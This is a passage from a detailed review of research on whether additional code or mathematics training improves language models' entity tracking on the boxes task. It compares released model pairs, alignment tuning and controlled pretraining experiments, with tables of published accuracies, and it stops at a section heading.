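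CodeLlama did better at every number of operations when each demonstration covered all the boxes rather than one. The test answer still begins with the box in question, so the model doesn't write out the other boxes first, and the improvement must come from the demonstrations, which show fourteen solved boxes instead of two. The choice of demonstrations mattered less for Llama, which did slightly better with the one-box version at five and seven operations. This suggests that the content of the demonstrations could also explain part of the difference that Kim and Schuster saw in the OpenAI models.

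None of these percentages is comparable with the 2023 results. Tang and colleagues reworded the opening descriptions and the moves, and their boxes start with fewer objects. They also compressed Llama's weights to 4 bits each and CodeLlama's to 8, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. The gap between Llama's 55.3% after seven operations and the just over 25% for text-davinci-003 therefore doesn't measure progress. Kim and colleagues stayed closer to the original, using the standard wording and the same two demonstrations, though they adjusted the prompt's format slightly for chat models.

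More demonstrations might help. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares two and five demonstrations for ChatGPT on a different state-tracking test. Accuracy declined more slowly with five, but the benefit lasted only a limited number of steps.

### Scores from multiple-choice versions

Some recent scores on this task come from models that choose among possible answers instead of writing one. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, uses the boxes task as a zero-shot test, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists it in the official evaluation for 2026. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) explains that, for next-word models, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable one as the model's choice.

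This avoids formatting problems, but it can favor short answers over correct ones. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token lowers it. If a model gave each token a probability of 1/10, a two-token answer would have a probability of 1/100 and a five-token answer 1/100,000, so the model would choose the shorter answer without using any information about the boxes.

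*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) shows that scores on the test can be misleading for masked models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Untrained models scored about 42%, far above chance, because the length of the answer options and how common their words are affected the results. The score fell during training. At every stage, questions with five operations were the easiest and questions with none were the hardest, the reverse of what entity tracking would produce. The paper traces an apparent 17-point gain from starting the model with visual information to the untrained model's inflated score taking longer to fall.

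These figures are for masked models, and next-word models may behave differently. But testing a model before training takes almost no compute, and a BabyLM score on this task means little without that baseline.

### Step-by-step answers and current models

No preprint available by October 2026 seems to report results on the boxes task itself for a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out its working at length before it answers. The evidence for the strongest current systems comes from close variants of the task, in which things swap places instead of going in and out of boxes.

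In every prompt described so far, the model answers immediately, whereas in chain-of-thought prompting it writes out intermediate steps first. For the boxes task, it would note the contents after each operation and take its answer from the last note. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the model only has to track entities over a short piece of text at a time. *WMIP* (2026) cites an early result on an object-swapping test, where three models from 2022 went from near chance to between 53% and 85% with chain-of-thought prompting.

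*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison, although the models it covers date from 2024 or earlier. In its HandSwap task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing. The model reads a list of up to ten exchanges, such as "Person A swaps hands with Person B", and must then say what one person is holding. The prompt includes one solved example and the three possible answers, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

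HandSwap is easier than the boxes task in one respect, because it has only three possible answers. But its swaps never name the objects, so the last-mention rule doesn't help, just as it doesn't for the unnamed objects in MoveContents, and the model has to follow a chain of swaps. The table shows percent accuracy at several swap counts, with 50 scenarios for each figure. The counts include swaps that don't involve the person in the question.

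| Model and prompt | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct | 62 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 84 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B, direct | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Llama 3 70B drops to chance within a few swaps when it answers directly, but stays well above chance throughout with chain of thought. GPT-4o gets nearly everything right either way, though this doesn't show that it can do the task without intermediate steps. On a related task in which people standing in a line swap places, Rezaee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the length of GPT-4o's answers and the number of changes even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so the model was evidently writing out steps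 anyway.

For GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting, the same correlation was only 0.04. Its answers did not get longer as the number of changes grew, so it probably wasn't writing out the intermediate steps. The prompt may be part of the reason. The reasoning in its HandSwap example states only that, considering all the swaps, Person B is now holding the banana, so a model that imitated it would leave out the steps that help.

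Reasoning models don't need such an example, because their training already leads them to write out their reasoning at length. *MET-Bench* (2025) includes a text version of the shell game, in which cups change places and the model must say where the hidden ball is. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, had the highest accuracy over sequences of up to 100 moves. The accuracy of models without reasoning training dropped sharply after only a few moves. This comparison is no better at isolating the effect of training on code, since developers often train reasoning models on a lot of programming and mathematics, and writing out the steps would help even without that training.

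By 2026, the best models had little difficulty with short sequences of changes. On a test of running quantities in *WMIP*, GPT-5.2 got at least 19 of 20 questions right in every condition, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got only 13 right in one of them. Adding up quantities differs from listing a box's contents, but both require applying each change to the result of earlier ones.

Models still fail when they have to answer immediately. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a test of gemma-4-26b, an open model from Google, on three to five objects that swap locations. The test includes questions about where an object is and what the last swap was, and it repeats the location question with the current state written into the prompt. When the model got a location wrong, it could still report the swaps. It failed to work out the new state from them, rather than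 forgetting the swaps or misunderstanding the question.

Longer sequences also remain hard, because small error rates add up. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on sequential problems of 5 to 50 steps. On one group of problems, a Claude model had an estimated 98.7% chance of completing each step correctly. At that rate, it would complete all 50 steps correctly about 52% of the time (0.987⁵⁰), and its actual accuracy was 55%. Over twelve steps, the most operations in a boxes scenario, the same rate would give about 85%. If current models are this reliable on boxes, telling them apart will require scenarios much longer than those of 2023.

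## Released models with and without additional code or mathematics training

Text-davinci-003 passed the boxes task and davinci failed it, but the models differ in both code training and human feedback. To separate the effects of the two, Kim and Schuster tested four more OpenAI models.

| Model | Series | Trained on code | Tuning after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | no | none |
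| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | no | human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | no | human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | yes | none |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | yes | human demonstrations and highly rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | yes | reinforcement learning on human feedback |

The three GPT-3.5 models did best, as expected if training on code were the cause. If human feedback were the cause, the four tuned models should have done well and the two untuned ones badly, but code-davinci-002 was among the best three despite having no tuning.

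Human feedback is a poor explanation for these results, because code-davinci-002 did well without it, while davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-001 did badly despite having it. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning only on text-davinci-003, so the comparison doesn't test how that method would affect a model trained mainly on text.

The evidence for code is weaker. The models trained on code are exactly the GPT-3.5 models, so any other change OpenAI made between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could explain the difference in performance. OpenAI had disclosed too little about the size and training of the GPT-3.5 models to rule this out. If all three GPT-3.5 models came from the same pretraining run, the comparison of six models is effectively between two pretraining runs.

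Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Madaan and colleagues (2022) found that code models such as Codex did better on ProPara, a test that uses science texts, than models trained mainly on text. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-3 at keeping track of objects that change location. The second study uses a different test from Kim and colleagues but compares the same two model series, so it can't show which difference between the series explains the improvement.

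### Five pairs of open models

A better comparison needs two models whose training the developers have described, one made by training the other further on code. Kim and colleagues tested five such pairs in 2024. Three compare Meta's Llama 2 with Code Llama, at 7 billion (7B), 13B and 70B weights. The other two compare DeepSeek 7B with DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and Google's Gemma with CodeGemma. Google calls the Gemma models 7B, though Kim and colleagues mostly list them as 8B.

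The comparison used 5,012 questions from the standard version of the boxes task, with the two demonstrations from 2023, and each model had to list the contents of all seven boxes. The last-mention rule is enough to answer all of these questions, so the results can't show whether code training helps with unnamed or ambiguous objects.

To keep the answers in the requested format, Kim and colleagues used constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that doesn't fit a set pattern. The pattern required "Box 0 contains", then any words, then a comma and "Box 1 contains", and so on to Box 6. The model filled in only the objects in each box, or "nothing".

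The format constraint raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy over all questions from 54.95% to 62.13%. Code Llama 70B scored 69.77% on the same measure, so the gap between the two models (about 8 points) is only slightly larger than the effect of the constraint (about 7 points). Without the constraint, a code model that only followed the format more reliably would have appeared better at tracking entities.

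The table shows percent accuracy by operation count. The last column is the average over all non-trivial cases, with each count weighted by its number of questions.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,303 | 1,410 | 1,083 | 651 | 288 | 142 | 106 | 29 | 3,709 |
| Random baseline | 41.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
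| Llama 2 7B | 65.5 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Code Llama 7B | 90.9 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.1 | 25.2 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| Code Llama 13B | 95.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 | 26.4 | 13.8 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99.0 | 71.9 | 43.7 | 31.2 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 25.5 | 27.6 | 49.2 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99.4 | 76.6 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 43.4 | 37.9 | 59.4 |
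| DeepSeek 7B | 71.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97.2 | 57.5 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 19.1 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 13.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 95.8 | 45.8 | 14.0 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 24.0 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 91.3 | 53.8 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 30.2 |

In three of the pairs, the model with additional code training did much better. On the non-trivial cases, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 38.4% for DeepSeek, from 17.9% to 40.4% for Llama 2 13B and from 49.2% to 59.4% for Llama 2 70B. The gain at 70B was larger on questions with more operations, rising from about 5 percentage points at one operation to 16 at three and 19 at four. The results for seven operations mean little because they come from only 29 questions, of which Code Llama 70B answered three more correctly than Llama 2 70B.

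The other two pairs gained much less. Llama 2 7B rose from 5.8% to 11.2%, still below the random baseline of 14.1%. CodeGemma beat Gemma by about 8 points at one and two operations, but at three or more it did about as well as guessing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that additional code training "leads to consistent improvements across model families and sizes". The direction is consistent, since the code model had the higher average on non-trivial cases in all five pairs. But the size of the improvement ranges from about 5 to 32 points, and in one pair neither model does better than guessing. Three of the five pairs also share a developer and a code dataset, so the five results aren't independent confirmations.

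### Copying errors in the starting models

The largest gains came in pairs whose base models had trouble with the trivial cases, the questions about untouched boxes. DeepSeek got 71.8% of these right and Llama 2 13B got 77.1%, while their code versions got over 95%. Perhaps code training mainly taught these models to follow the prompt, which also raised their scores on the non-trivial cases.

A rough calculation suggests that general failures to follow the prompt would explain only a small part of the gain in either pair of models. Suppose that all errors on untouched boxes come from such failures, and that the failures are just as common on changed boxes. DeepSeek then followed the prompt on 71.8% of the non-trivial cases, and its accuracy on those rises from 6.5% to 6.5/0.718, or about 9%, when only the cases where it followed the prompt are counted. The same correction gives about 40%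 for DeepSeek-Coder, and about 23% and 42% for the 13B pair.

The correction doesn't account for a model that follows the format perfectly but repeats the opening description, as the answer in the first demonstration does. Such a model would get every untouched box right and nearly every changed box wrong, even if it could have tracked the changes.

This objection applies less to the 70B pair. Both models copied almost perfectly (99.0% and 99.4%), and Llama 2 70B got 72% of the one-operation questions right, so it can't have mistaken the task for repetition very often. Code Llama 70B still did better, especially when several operations affected the box. This pair is the best evidence that code training is associated with better tracking, although its average gain is only a third of DeepSeek's.

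### Model size and the amount of code

Kim and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the uneven gains. Larger models may benefit more from code, and training on more code may help more. They put the amount of code at 500 billion tokens for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder, but the developers' reports complicate this account.

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained the 70B model on 1 trillion additional tokens, twice as many as the smaller models, and gives the share of code as 85%. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) gives 70% for the model that Kim and colleagues tested, and *CodeGemma* (Zhao, Hui and colleagues, 2024) gives 80% for its model. The next table lists the number of code tokens for each model, calculated from these shares and the token totals, beside its gain on non-trivial cases.

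| Code model | Additional tokens | Code among them | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 500 billion | 400 billion | 6.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 425 billion | 5.5 |
| Code Llama 13B | 500 billion | 425 billion | 22.5 |
| Code Llama 70B | 1 trillion | 850 billion | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 31.9 |

Among the three smallest models, those trained on more code gained more. Training on around 400 billion tokens of code went with a gain of about 6 points, and training on 1.4 trillion went with a gain of 32. But DeepSeek-Coder also differs from the others in its company, starting model and data, and three models are too few to separate the effect of the amount of code from the effects of other differences.

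The evidence that larger models gain more from code training comes mainly from Code Llama 7B and 13B, which had the same amount of additional training. The 13B model gained four times as much as the 7B model. The 70B model gained less than the 13B model, even though it had twice the additional training. Its starting model, Llama 2 70B, had less room to improve but still got half of the non-trivial cases wrong. Code training removed about 6% of the starting model's errors at 7B, 27% at 13B and 20% at 70B.

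A model can do well on the standard task without additional code training. Llama 2 70B had none, and it scored 49.2%, higher than both Code Llama 13B and Code Llama 34B, which scored 45.5%. (Kim and colleagues didn't test a 34B Llama 2, so the code experiment has no base model to compare with Code Llama 34B.) Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that the general model Llama-3.1-70B did far better than CodeLlama-13B, though those two models differ in generation as well as size.

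Drożdż and Heilbron therefore put it too strongly when they say the earlier papers claim that entity tracking needs at least 13 billion weights with 500 billion additional code tokens, or 7 billion weights with 2 trillion. Kim and colleagues' own figures contradict such a minimum, at least if a larger model can make up for a lack of code training.

All of the starting models had already been trained on some code. According to Rozière and colleagues, code made up 80 billion of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's training, or 4%, and *Gemma* (2024) introduces Gemma as a family of models for text and code. The pairs therefore compare models trained on some code with models trained on much more, and can't show how well a model would do with none.

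### Whether the pairs differ only in code

Kim and colleagues chose pairs of models that, according to published descriptions, differ only in their pretraining data. The choice of version matters because the name DeepSeek-Coder covers models with different training histories. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes the original series as trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code. A comparison between one of those models and DeepSeek 7B would have been between two unrelated models.

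In all five pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, one model was made by training the other further. The appendix to their paper shows that they used version 1.5 of DeepSeek-Coder, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-LLM-7B Base, and compared it with that base model. Code Llama likewise started from the weights of Llama 2 at the same size, and CodeGemma from those of Gemma.

However, the developers changed more than the data. Meta trained all three Code Llama models in these pairs to fill in missing passages. It moved a middle part of most documents to the end, so the model had to predict that part from the text on both sides. Google did the same with CodeGemma. Meta also gave Code Llama a final stage of training on sequences of 16,384 tokens, four times the length Llama 2 could handle. Both changes could conceivably make a model better at connecting distant parts of a text, whether or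 not the text is code.

The DeepSeek pair shows that neither change is necessary for a large gain. *DeepSeek-Coder* reports that version 1.5 learned only by predicting the next token, on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. It improved more than any of the others. Longer sequences were unlikely to matter much, since a boxes prompt with two demonstrations is well under 4,000 tokens. Rozière and colleagues found that the long-sequence stage slightly lowered Code Llama's scores on short programming tests.

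The added data is a bigger problem, because much of it wasn't code. Code Llama's additional training data included 8% natural-language text related to code and 7% general text, and CodeGemma's included 20% natural language. For DeepSeek-Coder, 30% of the 2 trillion tokens were not source code. That is 600 billion tokens, more than the entire additional training of Code Llama 7B or 13B. Markdown files and pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange made up 10% of the 2 trillion tokens, natural language related to code made up 7%, and material related to mathematics made up another 7%, or 140 billion tokens. Any of this non-code data could have contributed to the gain.

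The code models may have improved only because they had more training in total, and no pair in the study rules this out. Testing it would require training Llama 2 13B on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text and checking whether it improves as much as Code Llama 13B did.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Code Llama did not simply improve at everything. In tests by Rozière and colleagues, it did worse than Llama 2 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren, at every size for which they report both. Accuracy fell from 14.7% to 13.0% at 7B, from 24.2% to 20.8% at 13B and from 42.2% to 32.7% at 34B. These problems are in English and usually take several steps, so a general improvement should have raised accuracy on them. The same additional training more than doubled the 13B model's accuracy on the non-trivial boxes questions.

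This makes "more training" a less plausible explanation for the 13B result, though another 500 billion tokens of prose might also have helped with boxes. It is also unclear which feature of the code data mattered. Code Llama may have learned to track changing values, or it may have become better at using prompts with a rigid layout, like the "Description:" and "Statement:" labels used here. The study used a single set of demonstrations, and Llama-3.1-70B's scores in Tang and colleagues' tests show how much a prompt can matter.

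Kim and colleagues did not test the original DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which could help show whether heavy training on code is enough for the boxes task. It was trained mostly on code from the start, and its developers found it much weaker in natural language than version 1.5. It scored 36.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 49.1% for version 1.5. If heavy training on code is enough, the original should do well on the boxes task despite its weaker English. If it fails, that would suggest that the code has to build on a good general model. Experiments that control the data mixture during pretraining, which the next section covers, test this more directly.

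### Additional training on mathematics

Mathematical text is also highly structured, and a solution often depends on values worked out a few lines earlier, so Kim and colleagues also tested models with additional mathematics training. Their starting models were Code Llama at 7B and 34B, DeepSeek-Coder, and Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model. (They also retested FLoat, a Llama 7B model fine-tuned on arithmetic, and found almost no gain.) The table shows accuracy on the non-trivial cases.

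| Starting model | Model with additional mathematics | Starting model's accuracy (%) | Mathematics model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Llemma 7B | 11.2 | 16.4 |
| Code Llama 34B | Llemma 34B | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenMathMistral 7B | 28.0 | 19.7 |

Llemma 34B's advantage over Code Llama 34B (47.86% against 45.46%) comes almost entirely from boxes with one or two operations. With three or more operations, the two models score nearly the same. DeepSeek-Math did slightly better than DeepSeek-Coder at every operation count except five. OpenMathMistral did worse than Mistral at every count except seven, where it got six of the 29 questions right and Mistral got three.

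Kim and colleagues conclude that additional mathematics training brings no consistent improvement and marginal gains at best. The gains are small, but Llemma 7B improved on Code Llama 7B by about 5 points, nearly the same amount by which Code Llama 7B improved on Llama 2 7B. Llemma 7B also beat the random baseline at one operation, which Code Llama 7B didn't. Kim and colleagues count Code Llama 7B's gain toward a consistent benefit of code and Llemma 7B's toward an inconsistent benefit of mathematics. If a 5-point gain at this size is meaningful for code, it should be meaningful for mathematics too.

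The inconsistency in the table comes from OpenMathMistral, and there are reasons to treat that model separately. NVIDIA made it by training Mistral on OpenMathInstruct-1, a synthetic dataset of 1.8 million solutions written as answers to instructions. After the training, OpenMathMistral's accuracy on untouched boxes, which tests copying, also fell from 96.0% to 90.9%. This narrow training may simply have made the model less able to follow an unrelated prompt.

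The dataset was also small. Kim and colleagues report that it was 1.5 GB, which they call two orders of magnitude smaller than Code Llama's 500 billion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, 1.5 GB is under 400 million tokens, so the difference is closer to three orders of magnitude. Additional code training on that scale would not be expected to help much either.

DeepSeek-Math's 120 billion tokens of mathematics make for a fairer comparison in size, but its starting model, DeepSeek-Coder, had already been trained on a great deal of code, as had Llemma's. If code and mathematics teach some of the same skills, such models have less to gain from mathematics. DeepSeek-Coder had also seen about 140 billion tokens of text related to mathematics, more than DeepSeek-Math added. DeepSeek-Math's additional training included code too, so its small improvement might not come from the mathematics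 at all.

The comparison doesn't include a general model further trained on a hundred billion tokens or more of ordinary mathematical text without additional code. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the mathematics models that started from general models were all trained on data in instruction format, while those trained on other mathematical text all started from code models. The results therefore show that mathematics training adds little to a model already trained on a lot of code, but not whether it could have replaced the code.

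### Alignment tuning

The same study compares models before and after alignment tuning, which can help show whether a model fails at tracking or at understanding the prompt. For each tuned model, Kim and colleagues tried the ordinary prompt and one laid out as a conversation, and kept whichever worked better on a separate set of questions. This gives the tuned models a small advantage, since the untuned models had only one prompt. The table shows accuracy on the non-trivial cases.

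| Family and size | General model, before tuning | General model, after tuning | Code model, before tuning | Code model, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.8 | 24.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9 | 24.2 | 40.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6.5 | 18.9 | 38.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.0 | 31.8 | 30.2 | 39.4 |

All five general models improved, and within the Llama 2 family the smallest improved most. Results for the code models were more mixed. DeepSeek-Coder got worse, and Code Llama 13B improved from 60.8% to 71.1% at one operation but did worse at three to six operations. On average, the general models gained about twice as much as the code models, though at 70B and in the Gemma family the code model gained more.

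Code Llama 70B Instruct has the best score in the study, 64.9%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the combination of code and alignment tuning. They compare it with Code Llama 70B, which scores 59.4%. But Rozière and colleagues report that Meta trained the Instruct model from Code Llama – Python 70B, which had further training on mostly Python code (100 billion tokens, by their general description of the Python models). The higher score could therefore come from the Python code, the alignment tuning or both.

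Tuning data can also contain code and mathematics, which further complicates the comparison. Meta's tuning data included about 14,000 programming problems with solutions that had passed automatic tests. *CodeGemma* reports that Google tuned the model on several sets of mathematics problems and on synthetic code.

At 7B, alignment tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy by 19 points, while training on 425 billion tokens of code raised it by about 5. The tuned general model scored slightly higher than the tuned code model. Llama 2 7B could evidently track more than its score before tuning indicated, and Code Llama 7B's small advantage may have come from handling the prompt better.

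In the other four pairs, the code model still leads after tuning, by 20 points at 13B, 12 at 70B, 15 for DeepSeek and 8 for Gemma. If code training had only helped models understand the prompt, tuning should have closed most of these gaps, because it also teaches general models to follow instructions. The gap shrank by more than half for DeepSeek, from 32 points to 15, so prompt handling probably accounts for some of DeepSeek's gain, the largest in the study. The gap barely changed at 13B and grew slightly at 70B and for Gemma.

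## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of code

In every released pair, the code model had more training than its starting model, so comparing the two can't show whether code or extra training caused a difference in scores. Researchers can isolate the effect of code by training models from scratch with the same architecture and amount of data, changing only the share of code. They can also repeat each run from several random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance, and test many shares of code instead of comparing a little with a lot.

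Holding the total number of training tokens fixed also makes results hard to interpret, because each token of code replaces a token of text. If a model trained on more code does worse at something, the code may have hurt it, or it may just have seen too little English. The controlled studies described below also didn't use the boxes task, so their results are relevant to it only where their tests require similar abilities.

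### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran two versions of the experiment to deal with the loss of text. They trained models with 374 million weights on text from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and code from public GitHub repositories. For each mixture, they trained five models from different random seeds.

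In the "competitive" setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from 0 to 90%. In the "additive" setting, every model saw 132 billion tokens of text, with code added on top. If m is the share of code, text makes up the remaining 1 − m of the data, so the total is

N_total = N_lang / (1 − m).

When code makes up half the mixture (m = 0.5), the total is 132 / 0.5 = 264 billion tokens. The total grows quickly as m approaches 1 (a 90% share would require 1.32 trillion tokens), so Petty and colleagues stopped at 50%. For each additive mixture, they also trained a control on the same total number of tokens, all text.

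| Model | Text (billion tokens) | Code (billion tokens) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Competitive, 50% code | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| Additive, 50% code | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| Text-only control | 264 | 0 | 264 |

The last two rows give the comparison that the released pairs lack. Both models were trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text and then on another 132 billion tokens, which were code for one model and more text for the other.

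### Effects on parsing and on English sentences

Petty and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three tasks that test whether a model can combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS, the model translates a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that records who ate what. COGS-vf is the same task with simpler formulas. In English Passivization, the model rewrites an active sentence as a passive one, so its output is ordinary English.

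The two COGS tasks have an easier and a harder kind of test question. The easier kind uses a known word in a new role, for example "hedgehog" as a subject when it appeared only as an object in training. The harder kind uses a known structure in a new place, for example a phrase like "on the mat" attached to the subject when such phrases were attached only to objects in training.

For each task, the paper reports a straight line fitted to accuracy against the share of code. The next table shows what those lines imply for the two kinds of model trained on 264 billion tokens.

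| Task | Half code (%) | All text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, known word in a new role | 95 | 95 |
| COGS, known structure in a new place | 1 | 1 |
| COGS-vf, known word in a new role | 98 | 98 |
| COGS-vf, known structure in a new place | 24 | 15 |
| English Passivization | 64 | 82 |

Code clearly helped only on the harder questions of COGS-vf. Extra text didn't help there, so the gain can't come from longer training. Accuracy on the same questions also rose in the competitive setting, from about 19% with no code to 32% at 90% code, even though the models with 90% code had seen only a tenth as much text as those with none. Code hurt performance on passivization, where the text-only models did better. The figures for that task are rough, since the two fitted lines start 14 points apart although both start from the same models.

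Formulas and programs both need balanced parentheses, so code might have helped only by making the formulas well-formed. Petty and colleagues checked this by counting the outputs with balanced parentheses. In the competitive setting, the number of balanced outputs fell slightly on the harder COGS-vf questions as the share of code rose, while accuracy went up. The half-code models did produce more balanced outputs than the text-only controls, though, at about 66% compared with 59% by the fitted lines. Among balanced outputs alone, accuracy would still be about 37% for the half-code models and 25% for the controls, so well-formedness explains a small part of the difference.

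These results partly support the idea that models learn something useful for the boxes task from code. Parsing a sentence into a formula requires assigning things to roles correctly, which resembles binding an object to its box. But nothing in a COGS sentence changes state. The boxes task also requires an answer in English, and the fine-tuning task with English output is the one where code hurt performance.

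### BIG-bench and the problem of chance

The same study tested the models without demonstrations on BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, excluding the programming tasks. The table shows the tasks that Petty and colleagues discuss by name, using five-digit questions to represent arithmetic. Chance is one divided by the number of options in the paper's example of each task. The other columns come from the fitted lines.

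| Task | Chance (%) | No code (%) | Change at 50% code, competitive (points) | Change at 50% code, additive (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit arithmetic | 14 | 25 | +6 | +20 |
| Common morpheme | 25 | 36 | −5 | −2 |
| General knowledge | 17 | 25 | −4 | −5 |
| Fantasy reasoning | 50 | 55 | −2 | −3 |
| Implicatures | 50 | 52 | −1 | 0 |

Arithmetic improved most. The example problem is 68824 times 42716, with seven answer choices, two of which are "banana" and "house". The models without code did little better than the 20% a model would score by ruling out those two and guessing among the rest. In the competitive setting, accuracy peaked at a code share of 40% to 50% and then tended to fall. The gain in the additive setting was larger, but some of it may come from the extra training, because the paper's list of slopes for arithmetic doesn't include a text-only control.

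The models were near chance on the two yes-or-no tasks (fantasy reasoning and implicatures), so the small changes there are uninformative. Petty and colleagues list implicatures among the tasks that code harms in both settings, although its slope in the additive setting is very slightly positive.

BIG-bench has a task, much like HandSwap, in which people swap objects and the model must work out who ends up with what. The paper may include this task in its overall analysis, but it reports no separate result for it. The paper's models would probably have scored close to chance anyway, since even Llama 2 7B, which has nearly 20 times as many weights and had far more training, scored below the random baseline on the non-trivial boxes questions.

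Petty and colleagues compared the slopes of all BIG-bench tasks with slopes from shuffled data. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes varied more than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their 75th percentile was higher (p = 0.006). The average slope did not differ significantly. Code therefore made models better at some tasks and worse at others, but the paper's statement that code tends to improve performance in aggregate is stronger than this test supports.

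The paper also lists an R² beside each slope. R² normally measures how much of the variation a line explains, so it should be near 0 for a flat line. But the listed values are closest to 1 for the flattest lines, and one line with a slope of 0.000 has an R² of 1.000. The column must hold some other quantity, so it can't be used to judge how well the lines fit.

### The bAbI result

The controlled result closest to state tracking comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which studied what developers should do when they run out of text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion weights on 84 billion tokens each, mixing C4 text with Python code at ten different rates, with five seeds per mixture. They averaged scores on 19 language tasks, using zero to five demonstrations. Replacing up to half of the text with Python did not lower the average.

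One of the 19 tasks was bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions. In a typical story, people walk from room to room, and the task is to name the room one of them is in. Other bAbI questions test counting or simple deduction, so the score doesn't measure tracking alone. Models trained only on C4 scored 0.0%. Models trained with the smallest share of Python averaged 12.5%, with large variation between runs, and those trained with the largest share averaged 24.6%. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so more training can't explain the rise. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that code may teach models to track states over long stretches of text.

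They found the same contrast between two collections of web text. Models with 2.8 billion weights scored 0.0% on bAbI after training on C4, whose creators had removed anything resembling code. After training on OSCAR, a less filtered collection that probably includes some code, they scored 15.5%. But the OSCAR models had a lower average over all 19 tasks, 19.4% compared with 20.9% for the C4 models.

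But all five C4 models of each size scored 0.0%, however often their training data repeated, and a score of exactly zero is suspicious. A model that understood nothing about a story but answered with one of its rooms would be right some of the time, as the random baseline is on the boxes task. The C4 models therefore probably weren't giving answers of the right kind. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct room followed by a few extra words would count as wrong.

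C4 may have caused this problem. It includes only lines that end in a punctuation mark, so it contains almost no lines that consist of one bare word. Python and unfiltered web pages have plenty of such lines. If this is the reason for the zeros, even a small amount of code would raise the score sharply by teaching models how to stop, and the increase would not be evidence of better tracking.

Scores on WebNLG, a task where a model turns structured data records into sentences, also jumped as soon as Muennighoff and colleagues added code. The task involves no changes of state, but its input looks rather like code.

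The further rise from 12.5% to 24.6% is harder to explain by formatting alone, though at the smallest share of code some runs may have learned the format while others did not. Even 24.6% is no better than guessing among the rooms in a story that mentions only four. The bAbI result is consistent with code improving state tracking, but showing that it does would require comparing the models with a baseline that always guesses a place from the story.

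### Code before text, and code at the end

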